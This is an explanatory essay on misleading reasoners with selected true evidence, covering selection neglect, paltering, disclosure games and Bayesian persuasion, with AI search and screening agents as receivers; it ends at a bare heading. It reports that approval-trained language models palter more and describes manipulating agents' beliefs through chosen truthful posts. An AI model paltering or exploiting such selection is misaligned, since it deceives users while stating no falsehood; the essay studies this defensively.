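# Misleading AI reasoners with selected true evidence

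## How true statements can mislead a reasoner

A reasoner can reach a false conclusion from true statements alone if someone else has chosen them. Sellers, lawyers and campaigners mislead people this way every day, and economists and psychologists have studied it for decades. It now matters for language models, the AI systems that read and write text, because people have begun to give them material from interested parties. The sender is the party that chooses which facts to present, and the receiver is the reasoner that draws a conclusion from them. Either may be a person or an AI system.

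### Ten tests, four of them shown

Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad before any testing. A laboratory runs ten independent tests. A good product passes each test with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4. This product passes four and fails six. The manufacturer, as sender, shows a buyer the four passes, which are genuine, but doesn't mention the six failures.

Bayes' rule fixes how far the results should move the buyer. In its odds form it reads:

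odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim "the product is good", the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for a pass and 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, for a failure. Ratios from independent tests multiply. The buyer starts at odds of 1 to 1, so four passes taken at face value give odds of 1.5 to the fourth power, or about 5.06 to 1, which is an 83.5% probability that the product is good.

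A second buyer knows that the laboratory ran ten tests and that the manufacturer shows four passes whenever it has at least four. This buyer therefore learns only that at least four of the ten tests were passes. A good product achieves that with probability 0.945 and a bad one with probability 0.618. The likelihood ratio is 1.53, and the probability that the product is good is about 60%. Out of 1,000 good products and 1,000 bad ones, the manufacturer could present four passes for 945 of the good and 618 of the bad, so 60% of the products with four passes to show are good. The first buyer would be 83.5% sure that each of those 1,563 products was good.

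A third buyer sees all ten results. The four passes and six failures together give odds of 0.44 to 1, or a 31% chance that the product is good.

The ten results are the evidence pool, which is all the true facts the sender could have shown. The manufacturer's selection rule is how it picks from that pool. The first buyer's mistake is selection neglect, which means updating on the facts as if nobody had picked them. A naive receiver makes this mistake but otherwise applies Bayes' rule correctly. An informed receiver, like the second buyer, allows for the sender's motives and selection rule.

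The naive receiver calculates correctly, and its answer would be right if the manufacturer had picked four tests before seeing any results. If the manufacturer's rule were instead to show every pass, an informed receiver would infer that the other six tests failed and would answer 31%. The same four results can therefore warrant 83.5%, 60% or 31%, depending on how the manufacturer chose them. The number of tests run also matters. After a hundred tests, practically any product, good or bad, would have four passes to show, so an informed receiver would learn nothing from them.

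Allowing for selection corrects the receiver's confidence over many cases, but it does not recover the six hidden results, so the second buyer stops at 60% rather than 31%. The calculation also does not depend on malice, so a search engine that happened to rank passes above failures would do the same damage as a dishonest manufacturer.

People show selection neglect even when they know the selection rule. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. A participant saw one number, guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and then received more numbers from a computer that favoured those agreeing with the guess. Participants had to answer control questions about this rule before starting. For example, a participant might guess "high", see 130, 110, 130 and 150, and know that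 two numbers are missing. The visible numbers average 130, but the missing two must be low, and a low number is 70 on average, so the best estimate for all six is 110.

Many participants answered as if the missing numbers did not exist. Among those whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87% either made the full correction or simply averaged the numbers on the screen. A comparison group that received the same information, with stand-in values displayed for the missing numbers, did much better. When Enke reminded participants about the numbers they could not see, neglect fell by about half, which suggests that many people had never thought of them. Harder sums increased neglect, even though the correction itself was no harder. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same error in an investment game where players learned from other people's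 outcomes.

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to share this weakness, though experiments are needed to show whether they do. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) applies to them the idea from human psychology that people can use large amounts of data accurately while barely noticing where the data came from. On this account, a model can make errors because it tracks its sample so well.

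### What a truthful sender controls

The most familiar method is leaving facts out. For example, a financial adviser can mention a fund's strong past returns and omit its high risks. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from a language model's output.

A sender can also mislead a reasoner by changing the order of true events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of Amy, whose partner Mike was violent. The couple broke up, and Amy later went out with another man. If the sender describes the outing before the violence, a reader will think the outing caused the violence and blame Amy, even though both events happened.

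Repeating a true report can also mislead a reasoner, whether the repeats appear under one name or several. Scholten and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's image of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that its report is true. In the example of the ten tests, a single pass should raise the buyer's estimate from 50% to 60%. If three accounts accurately report that one pass and the buyer counts three separate passes, the estimate rises to 77%.

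Finally, the sender chooses which facts appear together. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes posts about the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. Some said a police officer was at the scene when the attack began, and others reported his death. Language models that read the posts together concluded that he was the first victim, which neither report establishes.

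Selection and repetition distort the receiver's estimate of how much evidence it has. Order and placement can lead the receiver to infer a link, such as a cause or a sequence, that none of the statements contains. A receiver could resist one of these errors and still make the other.

### Truth, support and acceptance

Discussions of misleading evidence often treat three questions as one: whether each statement is true, whether the statements together support the conclusion, and whether the receiver accepts it. In the example of the ten tests, all four reported passes are true. If support means what an informed receiver could properly infer from them, they support "good" only weakly, with a probability of 60%. The naive receiver accepts "good" and gives it a probability of 83.5%.

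Whether a model accepts a conclusion is a poor guide to whether the evidence supports it. Hu and colleagues built artificial worlds in which they could check what followed from what, and found that models responded in similar ways to narratives that established their conclusion and narratives that merely suggested it. A receiver can also be so suspicious of senders that it ignores well-supported claims. It would never fall for the manufacturer's four passes, but it would be useless as a judge of products. An experiment that counts only how often a receiver accepts bad conclusions therefore cannot distinguish good judgement from blanket distrust. An unsupported conclusion may also happen to be true, since many good products would have failed six tests out of ten.

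### Paltering

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define paltering as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression", and credit Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser with first applying the term in this context in 2009. They distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, in which the deceiver passively leaves a mistaken belief uncorrected.

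One of their examples shows all three. A company's sales have grown for ten years, but its negotiator expects them to be flat next year. If the other side asks about next year and the negotiator forecasts growth, that is a lie of commission. If the negotiator answers that sales have grown consistently for ten years, that is paltering. If the other side remarks that sales will surely keep rising and the negotiator says nothing, that is a lie of omission. The manufacturer with four passes is paltering, since it puts the passes forward to create an impression.

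Paltering is attractive partly because it feels more honest than lying. In one experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks by email whether the car has ever had problems. One group could either admit the problem or say that the car had never had any. The other group could either admit the problem or palter by replying that the car drives very smoothly and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit, which was true. The lie gave an 80% chance of a sale, the palter 60%, and admitting the problem 30%. Even so, 71% of the second group chose to palter, while 55% of the first group chose to lie. Participants rated the palter as more ethical than the lie (4.05 versus 2.12 on a seven-point scale). In the paper's other experiments, however, people who discovered that they had been misled by a palter judged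 it about as harshly as an outright lie.

The paper's third author is Francesca Gino, whose co-authors have since reviewed who collected the data in their joint work. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page that records their answers, three of the four say Gino had no part in collecting the data for the car experiment, and the fourth does not know.

Liang and colleagues applied the term "paltering" to language models. They found that training a model on human approval of its answers made paltering more frequent and more harmful, as we would expect if raters reward answers that leave a pleasing impression. A rule against stating falsehoods would not discourage paltering, because a palter contains no false statements.

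### Why checking each statement is not enough

The usual automated check on a long text splits it into small factual claims, compares each with a trusted source, and adds up the results. Zheng and colleagues tested this method on 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They broke each summary into its events, shuffled them, and had a language model write the new sequence as a smooth story. They then measured how well various checkers distinguished faithful summaries from shuffled ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FactScore, a well-known claim-by-claim checker, scored about 50. The same underlying model did better when given each text whole, but scored only 64.

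The tested model, GPT-4o mini, is old, and a current one might do much better at reading the whole text. A better model would not fix the claim-by-claim method, which discards the order of events before the checking starts. However, the test is a borderline case of misleading with true statements. The model that wrote the shuffled stories had instructions to treat each event as happening after the one before, and even one misplaced "then" is a false claim about time.

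Some fact-checking systems translate a claim into a formula and check whether it follows from verified facts. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, show how a claim can pass this test and still mislead. Suppose the one verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows that tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. A human reader of that second sentence will think that other countries may also face an increase, which nothing in the evidence supports. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, accepts the argument as a real limit on such methods, though one with less force for arithmetic claims.

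Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list what readers would probably infer from a claim, and then checking those inferences too, but they report no test of this method. It might well catch the tariff sentence. The four passed tests are a harder case, because readers would naturally infer that the product is probably good, and no one can check that without knowing about the other six tests.

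Human fact-checkers look for missing facts. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) describes the rating scale of the American outlet PolitiFact, which rates a statement "true" if it is accurate and nothing significant is missing, and "mostly false" if it contains some truth but ignores critical facts. But fact-checkers check only a small part of what people read, and they look first for falsehood. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand of Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Factual but vaccine-sceptical posts that no fact-checker had flagged did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as the flagged misinformation.

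Reach explains nearly all of that difference. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* notes that the flagged posts had a stronger effect per view, but far fewer people saw them. More than 50 million users saw a single Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, over six times the views of all the flagged content combined. The story was accurate, but it didn't say how many doctors had the vaccine and stayed well, so it gave readers almost no way to judge the risk.

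### AI systems that read what others choose

Search assistants are the most widely used AI systems in this position. Hu and colleagues point to Grok, which can search posts on the social network X and assemble an account of events from them, and to Reddit's AI search, which condenses users' posts and comments into answers. Anyone can post on either site, as often as they like and from more than one account, so a sender can use all four methods. Screening agents, which sort job applications or suppliers' bids, read documents written by people who want to be picked, and even an honest CV is a selection of true facts.

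AI systems have also begun to help decide disputes. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers such a service for commercial and construction cases that two parties argue on documents alone. According to AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their claims and evidence and may correct the AI's summaries. The AI then analyses the key issues and drafts an award. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft, which a human arbitrator revises before issuing the final award. The receiver at least has two senders with opposite interests, so each side has a reason to present evidence the other left out. Debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposing answers before a weaker judge, is meant to work the same way.

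## Theory: what a reasoner can infer from facts left out

In the ten-test example, the buyer who knew the manufacturer's rule could allow for the hidden results but could not recover them. Under some conditions, however, a receiver can infer a withheld fact from the sender's decision to withhold it. Economists study this with disclosure games, models in which the sender may withhold facts but cannot state false ones.

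### Why silence can give the sender away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. Buyers can count them after the sale, so they would detect a false label. But the seller may leave the box unlabelled, or write something vague such as "at least six apples". A buyer who reads that label should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. A seller who foresees this does best to state the exact number.

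The argument also works for a product whose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, if the seller can either prove the exact quality or say nothing. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would estimate quality at the average, 0.5, and sellers above 0.5 would gain by proving their quality. The remaining silent sellers would then lie between 0 and 0.5, so buyers would lower their estimate to 0.25, and sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 would speak up too. The estimate halves at each step until buyers take silence to mean a quality of zero. This process is called unravelling, and it makes withholding fail because buyers treat silence as bad news. Buyers go through these steps in their heads rather than by watching the market. Grossman stresses that they need no past experience of the seller, since they can work out in advance who would gain by staying silent.

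Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman with any number of facts, whose reports may be vague but never false. The salesman can always report everything, so any other report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, and estimates that are never too low can be right on average only if they are also never too high. The buyer therefore ends up exactly as well informed as if the salesman had reported everything.

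### What the argument assumes

Unravelling depends on the buyer knowing what the seller wants them to believe. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, imagine an election with ten voters, in which someone who knows all their views names three who support candidate A. This suggests that A will win if the speaker is a friend, who would pick typical voters, but it is weak evidence if the speaker is determined to persuade you that A will win.

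A receiver who does not know the sender's aim cannot treat silence as bad news. Suppose that every sender in the product example has proof of quality, but half want a high estimate and half want a low one. Those who want a high estimate hide any quality below 0.5, and those who want a low estimate hide any quality above it. The products with hidden quality then average 0.5, so the receiver learns nothing about quality from silence. Neither group has a reason to change what it hides.

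The receiver must also be able to respond to small differences. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows what can happen when the receiver has only a few possible actions. In a simple case of the model, a buyer will take a product with an add-on only if its expected quality is at least 0.75, and the seller earns nothing from any other sale. The seller can choose to prove only that quality is at least 0.5. Products between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, so the buyer accepts. A seller with quality 0.9 gains nothing by proving more, and a seller with quality 0.6 would lose the sale by doing so. With full information, the buyer would have refused half of these sales. Full disclosure is also a stable outcome of this game, so the theory does not settle which of the two will occur. A judge that can only accept or reject a claim is in the same position as this buyer.

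Unravelling requires disclosure to cost the sender little or nothing. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers but would have to give a patient years of medical training to explain how. If proof costs 0.1 on the product example's quality scale, sellers below 0.2 stay silent. This is because buyers value silent products at their average of 0.1, so a seller at 0.2 gains nothing by paying 0.1 to raise the estimate from 0.1 to 0.2. Verrecchia modelled costly disclosure in 1983, and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents the model as one of the standard exceptions to unravelling.

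Grossman shows that a warranty can replace proof when proof is too expensive. A seller who is confident that a car will not break down can cheaply promise to pay if it does, so buyers can infer that a car is poor when its seller offers less than full cover.

The most demanding assumption is that the receiver can check whether the sender has left anything out. Milgrom points out that his buyer can check both the facts about the product and the statement "I have reported everything I know." A real buyer can rarely check that statement.

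### When the sender may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One answer is that investors do not know whether the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this explanation in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager has no information or has bad news, so managers disclose only some of what they know. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and stays silent about a bad one, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means the result was bad or inconclusive.

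The product example shows how much the seller can hide. Quality is again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, but now only half of sellers have proof of it, whatever their quality. The rest can only stay silent. Let t be the buyer's estimate for a silent product. A seller with proof will show it if quality is above t and hide it if quality is below t. The silent sellers are therefore of two kinds:

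- Half of all sellers have no proof, and their products average 0.5.
- A further fraction t/2 have proof but hide it, and their products average t/2.

The buyer's estimate must equal the average over both groups:

t = (½ × ½ + t/2 × t/2) / (½ + t/2)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Every seller with proof of a quality below 0.41 hides it. The buyer cannot tell these sellers from honest sellers who have no proof, so the buyer values all their products at 0.41. That estimate is right on average, but it overvalues a hidden product of quality 0.1 and undervalues the honest sellers' products, which average 0.5.

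A naive receiver would treat silence as uninformative and value silent products at 0.5. Sellers who knew this would hide proof of any value below 0.5. A receiver who applied the unravelling argument without allowing for sellers who have no proof would value silent products at zero. Every seller with proof would then show it, but the receiver would badly undervalue the products of sellers who had none. The table compares the three receivers by their average squared error over all products, so lower is better.

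| Receiver | Estimate after silence | True average of silent products | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.063 |
| Informed | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.057 |
| Assumes the worst | 0 | 0.50 | 0.167 |

In this example, assuming the worst hurts the receiver far more than being naive does. The balance depends on how often sellers have proof. The cut-off falls from 0.41 to 0.24 if 90% of them have it, and to 0.09 if 99% do. Unravelling becomes more complete as the receiver becomes surer that the seller has proof, but even a 1% chance that a seller has none lets sellers of the worst 9% of products withhold theirs.

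The same difficulty arises when the receiver knows that the sender has some evidence but not how much. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers hedge funds, which often trade privately before they seek outside investors. The manager can leave the early weeks out of the trading record, and investors do not know when trading began. However long the record is, it could omit earlier losses, so investors can never be sure it is complete.

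In Jiang's model, managers still disclose some early losses. A record's face value depends on the number of good weeks minus the number of bad ones, so a manager might be expected to start the record wherever that difference is greatest. But if two starting points give the same difference, the manager shows the longer record. Investors are more suspicious of the shorter one, even though the two look equally good, because a manager can shorten a long record but can't lengthen a short one.

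### When only a few facts can be shown

A receiver may know exactly how much evidence exists but lack the time to read it all. Milgrom analysed a case in which a salesman has a known number of facts and a buyer can take in only some of them. In one stable outcome, the salesman always shows the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown. If the buyer in the ten-test example can read only four results, the omission of the other six is no longer a bad sign in itself, because the manufacturer could not have shown more than four.

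The receiver can still choose which facts to find convincing. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example in which a claim has five aspects, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The claim should be accepted if at least three are favourable. The speaker, who always wants the claim accepted, knows all five but can show at most two favourable ones.

The five aspects have 32 equally likely combinations, and in 16 of them the claim deserves acceptance. Suppose the listener accepts any claim shown to have two favourable aspects. Every deserving claim then succeeds, but so do the ten with exactly two favourable aspects, so the listener errs in 10 of 32 cases. A naive listener, who ignores how the two aspects were selected, would put the chance that the claim deserves acceptance at 7 in 8, or 87.5%, because only one of the three unknown aspects needs to be favourable. In fact, only 16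 of the 26 accepted claims deserve it, or about 62%.

Now suppose the listener divides the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accepts only if both favourable aspects come from the same group. Any claim with three favourable aspects must have two in one group, so every deserving claim still succeeds. The listener wrongly accepts only claims whose favourable aspects are exactly 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5, and so errs in 4 of 32 cases.

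No rule can do better. If only aspects 1, 2 and 3 of a claim are favourable, any pair the speaker can show for it is also available for an undeserving claim with only that pair favourable. The listener must therefore reject the deserving claim or accept at least one of three undeserving ones. The same is true of all ten claims with exactly three favourable aspects. Each pair belongs to only three of those ten claims, so three mistakes can account for at most nine of them, and the listener must make at least four. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that deciding some cases by lottery would not help.

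The five aspects are equally informative, so the grouping does not reflect any difference between them. It works because some speakers with undeserving claims have no qualifying pair to show, while every speaker with a deserving claim has one. The speaker must also know the rule, because someone with aspects 1, 2 and 4 favourable who showed 1 and 4 would fail despite having a good case.

Raising the standard of proof can have a similar effect. In another of their examples, a speaker has two independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and wants to show that they average at least 0.5, but can reveal only one. If the listener accepts any score above 0.5, it is wrong a quarter of the time. Requiring a score above two-thirds lowers the error rate to one-sixth, the lowest possible, though the listener then rejects some speakers with two moderately good scores.

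### Picking the best cases from a larger sample

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove that a chosen sample can be at least as good as a random one of the same size for a receiver who knows how the sender chose it. They compare a random sample with the same number of results taken from the top of a larger pool.

Suppose that each result is the true value plus a random error, and that the sender shows the receiver only the highest of ten results. If the errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest result is on average 1.54 above the truth. An informed receiver subtracts 1.54. The remaining error has a standard deviation of only 0.59, because the highest of ten normal results varies less than a single random one. The informed receiver's average squared error is therefore 0.34, compared with 1 if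 the sender had shown a randomly chosen result. A naive receiver subtracts nothing, and its average squared error rises from 1 to 2.71.

Whether selection helps an informed receiver depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which very large errors are more common than in a normal one, the highest of ten results varies more than a random one (a standard deviation of 1.24 rather than 1), and selection harms the receiver. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no greater than x. When the receiver sees a single result, Di Tillio and colleagues prove that selecting it from a larger pool always helps if the logarithm of −log F(x) curves downwards, as it does for normal errors, and always harms if it curves upwards, as it does for exponential ones. For the Gumbel distribution it is a straight line, and selection makes no difference. They prove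 a similar but stricter condition for samples of more than one result.

With a large enough pool, an informed receiver can sometimes learn the exact truth. This happens when the errors are normally distributed, and whenever they have an upper limit. For example, if each reading understates the true value by a random amount between 0 and 10, the highest of a thousand readings will fall short by about 0.01 on average. The ten-test example is different because the best possible result, a pass, is the same for both good and bad products.

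Letting students choose their exam questions can therefore make an exam more informative, but the effect of selection depends on the rule used. With normal errors, seeing the highest results from a pool helps the receiver, while seeing only results that exceeded a fixed threshold harms the receiver. The receiver must also know the size of the pool, because the right correction for the best of ten is too small for the best of a thousand. The theorems concern what the 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* calls anticipated selection, but a receiver shown a few impressive results often doesn't know how many others there were.

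### Committing to a decision rule

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) found in *Evidence Games* that, under natural conditions, a receiver gains nothing by committing in advance to a reward for each possible disclosure, including those that leave evidence out. The outcome is the same as when the receiver decides on a reward after seeing the evidence. One condition is that truth has a slight advantage. In Jiang's explanation, a sender who loses nothing by disclosing everything does so, and a receiver takes an unexpected disclosure at face value.

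The product example with proof held half the time shows why. Suppose the buyer announces an estimate s for silent products and sticks to it. A low s draws out more evidence but undervalues the sellers who have none. The average squared error is

½ × [1/12 + (s − ½)²] + s³/6

where the first part comes from sellers without proof and the second from sellers who hide it. The error is smallest when s² + 2s − 1 = 0. That is the equation from before, so the best estimate to announce is 0.41, which is what an informed buyer would have chosen anyway.

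Glazer and Rubinstein found the same for a listener who can only accept or reject. The listener doesn't have to promise to follow the five-aspect rule. When speakers know the rule, at least two-thirds of the claims supported by any acceptable pair deserve acceptance, so the listener has no reason to abandon it.

They also show that the result can fail with three possible actions. In their example, restated in terms of jobs, all applicants prefer job A to job B, and job B to nothing. 60% suit only job B and can prove it, while 40% suit only job A and have no proof. The employer does best to promise job B to those with proof and nothing to the rest, so that the applicants suited to B come forward. Once they have, the employer can see that everyone left suits job A and would like to hire them. If applicants expect that, those suited to B will hide their proof to get job A. The employer therefore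 benefits from being bound by its promise, because it would later want to break it.

People may not behave as the equivalence result predicts. According to Bates White's *Evidence games lying aversion and commitment*, which summarises a later test of the theory, commitment did change the outcome. People who dislike lying may reveal unfavourable evidence even when doing so is against their interest, and a receiver who commits in advance can design its rewards to make use of this.

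### How people respond to silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in a simple laboratory game between informed senders and uninformed receivers. Under full unravelling, senders would disclose everything except perhaps the very worst information. In the experiment, they disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, unless they received repeated feedback on their decisions. Their stated beliefs matched their actions, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than failing to act on a correct judgement.

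Senders expected this, and their expectations were accurate on average. How much they withheld was closely related to how they thought receivers would respond. Lenient receivers therefore lose both by overvaluing silence and by giving senders a reason to stay silent more often. The need for feedback fits poorly with Grossman's version of the argument, in which buyers work out by reasoning alone what a silent seller is hiding. It is consistent with Enke's finding that a reminder about the hidden numbers reduced selection neglect.

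### What an AI receiver would need to know

How suspicious an AI system should be of missing evidence depends on facts about the sender, so a general instruction to be suspicious would not be enough. Suppose a purchasing agent reads a supplier's brochure that gives no failure rate. The omission strongly suggests a bad rate if nearly all suppliers in that industry measure failure rates, but only weakly if half of them do. A language model may have learned in training what companies in an industry usually measure, and that information would improve its judgement more than being told to distrust suppliers.

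The system would also need information about who chose the material and what they wanted. That information is easily lost when a search tool returns a passage without its source, or when a user pastes in a list of facts that someone else compiled. The system would also need information about what the sender was free to include, since a supplier limited to two pages has an innocent reason for leaving things out. If the sender picked its best results, the system would need the total number it chose from, which can't be determined from the selected results alone.

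Even a receiver that knew all this would get the full benefit only if senders knew that it did. Suppose that every seller in the product example has proof but expects naive buyers. Sellers whose products are below 0.5 will stay silent. A sceptical buyer they didn't expect can correctly value these products at 0.25 on average but cannot tell a product of quality 0.05 from one of 0.45. If the sellers had expected a sceptic, they would have shown their proof. An AI system that reads web pages written for human customers is in the same position as this buyer. It can discount what it reads, but the writers have already decided what to leave out, expecting more lenient readers.

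## Theory: Bayesian persuasion and its limits

In a disclosure game, the sender already has the facts and decides which to reveal. A sender can also act earlier by choosing which facts anyone will find out, as a drug company does when it chooses which trials to run. Economists study this with Bayesian persuasion, a model in which the sender commits in advance to a rule for what the receiver will learn. The receiver knows the rule and updates correctly by Bayes' theorem, but the sender can still change what the receiver does.

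### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full result.

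Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

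The report can be entirely true. For example, it might state that the defendant was near the scene that night, which could be true of every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones.

### Why 60% is the limit

An investigation sorts defendants into groups, and the judge's belief about each group is the share of it that is guilty. Sorting cannot change the total number of guilty defendants. The judge's beliefs after the evidence, called posteriors, must therefore average out to the belief before it, called the prior:

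average posterior = prior

In the example, 40% of defendants end up with a 0% probability of guilt and 60% with a 50% probability, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The constraint also shows why the prosecutor can't get more convictions. At least half of the defendants in any group the judge convicts must be guilty, so 30 guilty defendants allow at most 60 convictions. If the judge required a 90% probability of guilt, the maximum would be 33.

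Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, because for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation produces it. The sender's best result can therefore be found on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the judge's belief, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff, which is 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. The graph is flat at 0 for beliefs below 0.5, then jumps to 1. If an investigation can lead to either of two beliefs, the prosecutor's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points on the graph for those beliefs.

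The sender's best possible payoff at each prior is given by the concave envelope, the line a string would follow if stretched tightly over the graph. Here the envelope runs straight from a payoff of 0 at belief 0 to a payoff of 1 at belief 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the 60% conviction rate. The sender gains from persuasion whenever the envelope lies above the graph at the prior.

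The shape of the graph also determines how much a sender should reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who can pay for a study to influence a politician. The politician wants the policy that is best for society, while the lobbyist's preferred policy depends partly on what is best and partly on a fixed target. The lobbyist should pay for a study that reveals everything if what is best counts for more than half of that preference, and for no study if it counts for less. A slanted study is never the best choice in this example, although industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that this may be because the intended audience is not fully rational, because lobbyists can distort results afterwards, or because lobbyists' interests differ from those in the example.

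### What an informed receiver can count on

The investigation does not harm the judge on average. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right 70% of the time. With the investigation, out of 100 defendants, she correctly convicts 30, correctly acquits 40 and wrongly convicts 30, so she is still right 70% of the time.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information Bargaining* that the receiver can always ignore the sender and act on the prior. A receiver that correctly understands the sender's selection rule departs from that default only when the evidence makes another action at least as good, so on average it does no worse than it would by acting on the prior. This holds for any selection rule, including the manufacturer's in the ten-test example.

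However, the guarantee covers only the receiver's own average result. The 30 innocent people in prison are much worse off, and an informed user can still become confident of a falsehood in some conversations. The guarantee also compares the receiver's result with what they would get by ignoring the sender, rather than by learning the truth. A fully revealing investigation would have made every verdict correct.

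A judge can do better if she has even weak evidence of her own. Suppose she can run a test that gives the right answer two times in three. Without the prosecutor's investigation, this test would be useless, because a positive result would raise the probability of guilt from 30% to only 46%, which is too low to convict. But a prosecutor who knows about the test must make the case strong enough that the judge would convict even after a negative result, which requires a 67% probability of guilt before the test. The prosecutor's best investigation then incriminates 15 innocent defendants out of every 100 defendants, instead of 30. The judge convicts 45% of defendants and is right in 85% of cases, even though her test never changes a verdict.

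The judge could also gain by committing to a rule of her own. If she announced that she would convict only on conclusive proof, and the prosecutor believed her, his best choice would be a fully revealing investigation. Hart, Kremer and Perry found that a receiver gains nothing by committing, but in their model the evidence already exists, whereas here the sender decides what evidence to create. The judge must be able to keep her promise, since a 60% probability of guilt would tempt her to convict.

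### Receivers with a wrong model

A receiver that misunderstands how the sender produces the evidence has no such protection. Suppose the judge believes that investigations incriminate only 10% of innocent defendants, whatever the prosecutor does. She will apply Bayes' rule correctly and conclude from an incriminating result that the defendant is 81% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor can then design an investigation that incriminates everyone, and the judge will convict everyone and be right only 30% of the time.

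Repetition can have nearly the same effect. Suppose an investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 90% of the innocent ones, and the prosecutor presents its result in nine documents. A judge who treats the documents as independent will put an incriminated defendant's probability of guilt at 53%. She will convict 93% of defendants, and only 37% of her verdicts will be correct. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) cites a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that a sender with enough linked pieces of evidence can get almost everything it wants from a receiver who makes this mistake.

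A sender can also supply a wrong model for interpreting the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who don't change the data but offer an interpretation of it, such as a story about what a fund's past returns imply for its future. In their theory, receivers prefer interpretations that fit the known data well, which can leave them worse off than if nobody had tried to persuade them. Even when receivers also hear the correct interpretation, they often adopt a wrong one because it fits the past data better.

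A receiver's wrong model can hurt the sender. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, consider a receiver who knows how likely each of two facts is but ignores the connection between them. According to an earlier version, *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024), this receiver can lose if the mistake makes it overestimate how often its interests match the sender's, but benefits at the sender's expense if the mistake makes it overestimate how often they conflict.

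### What commitment adds

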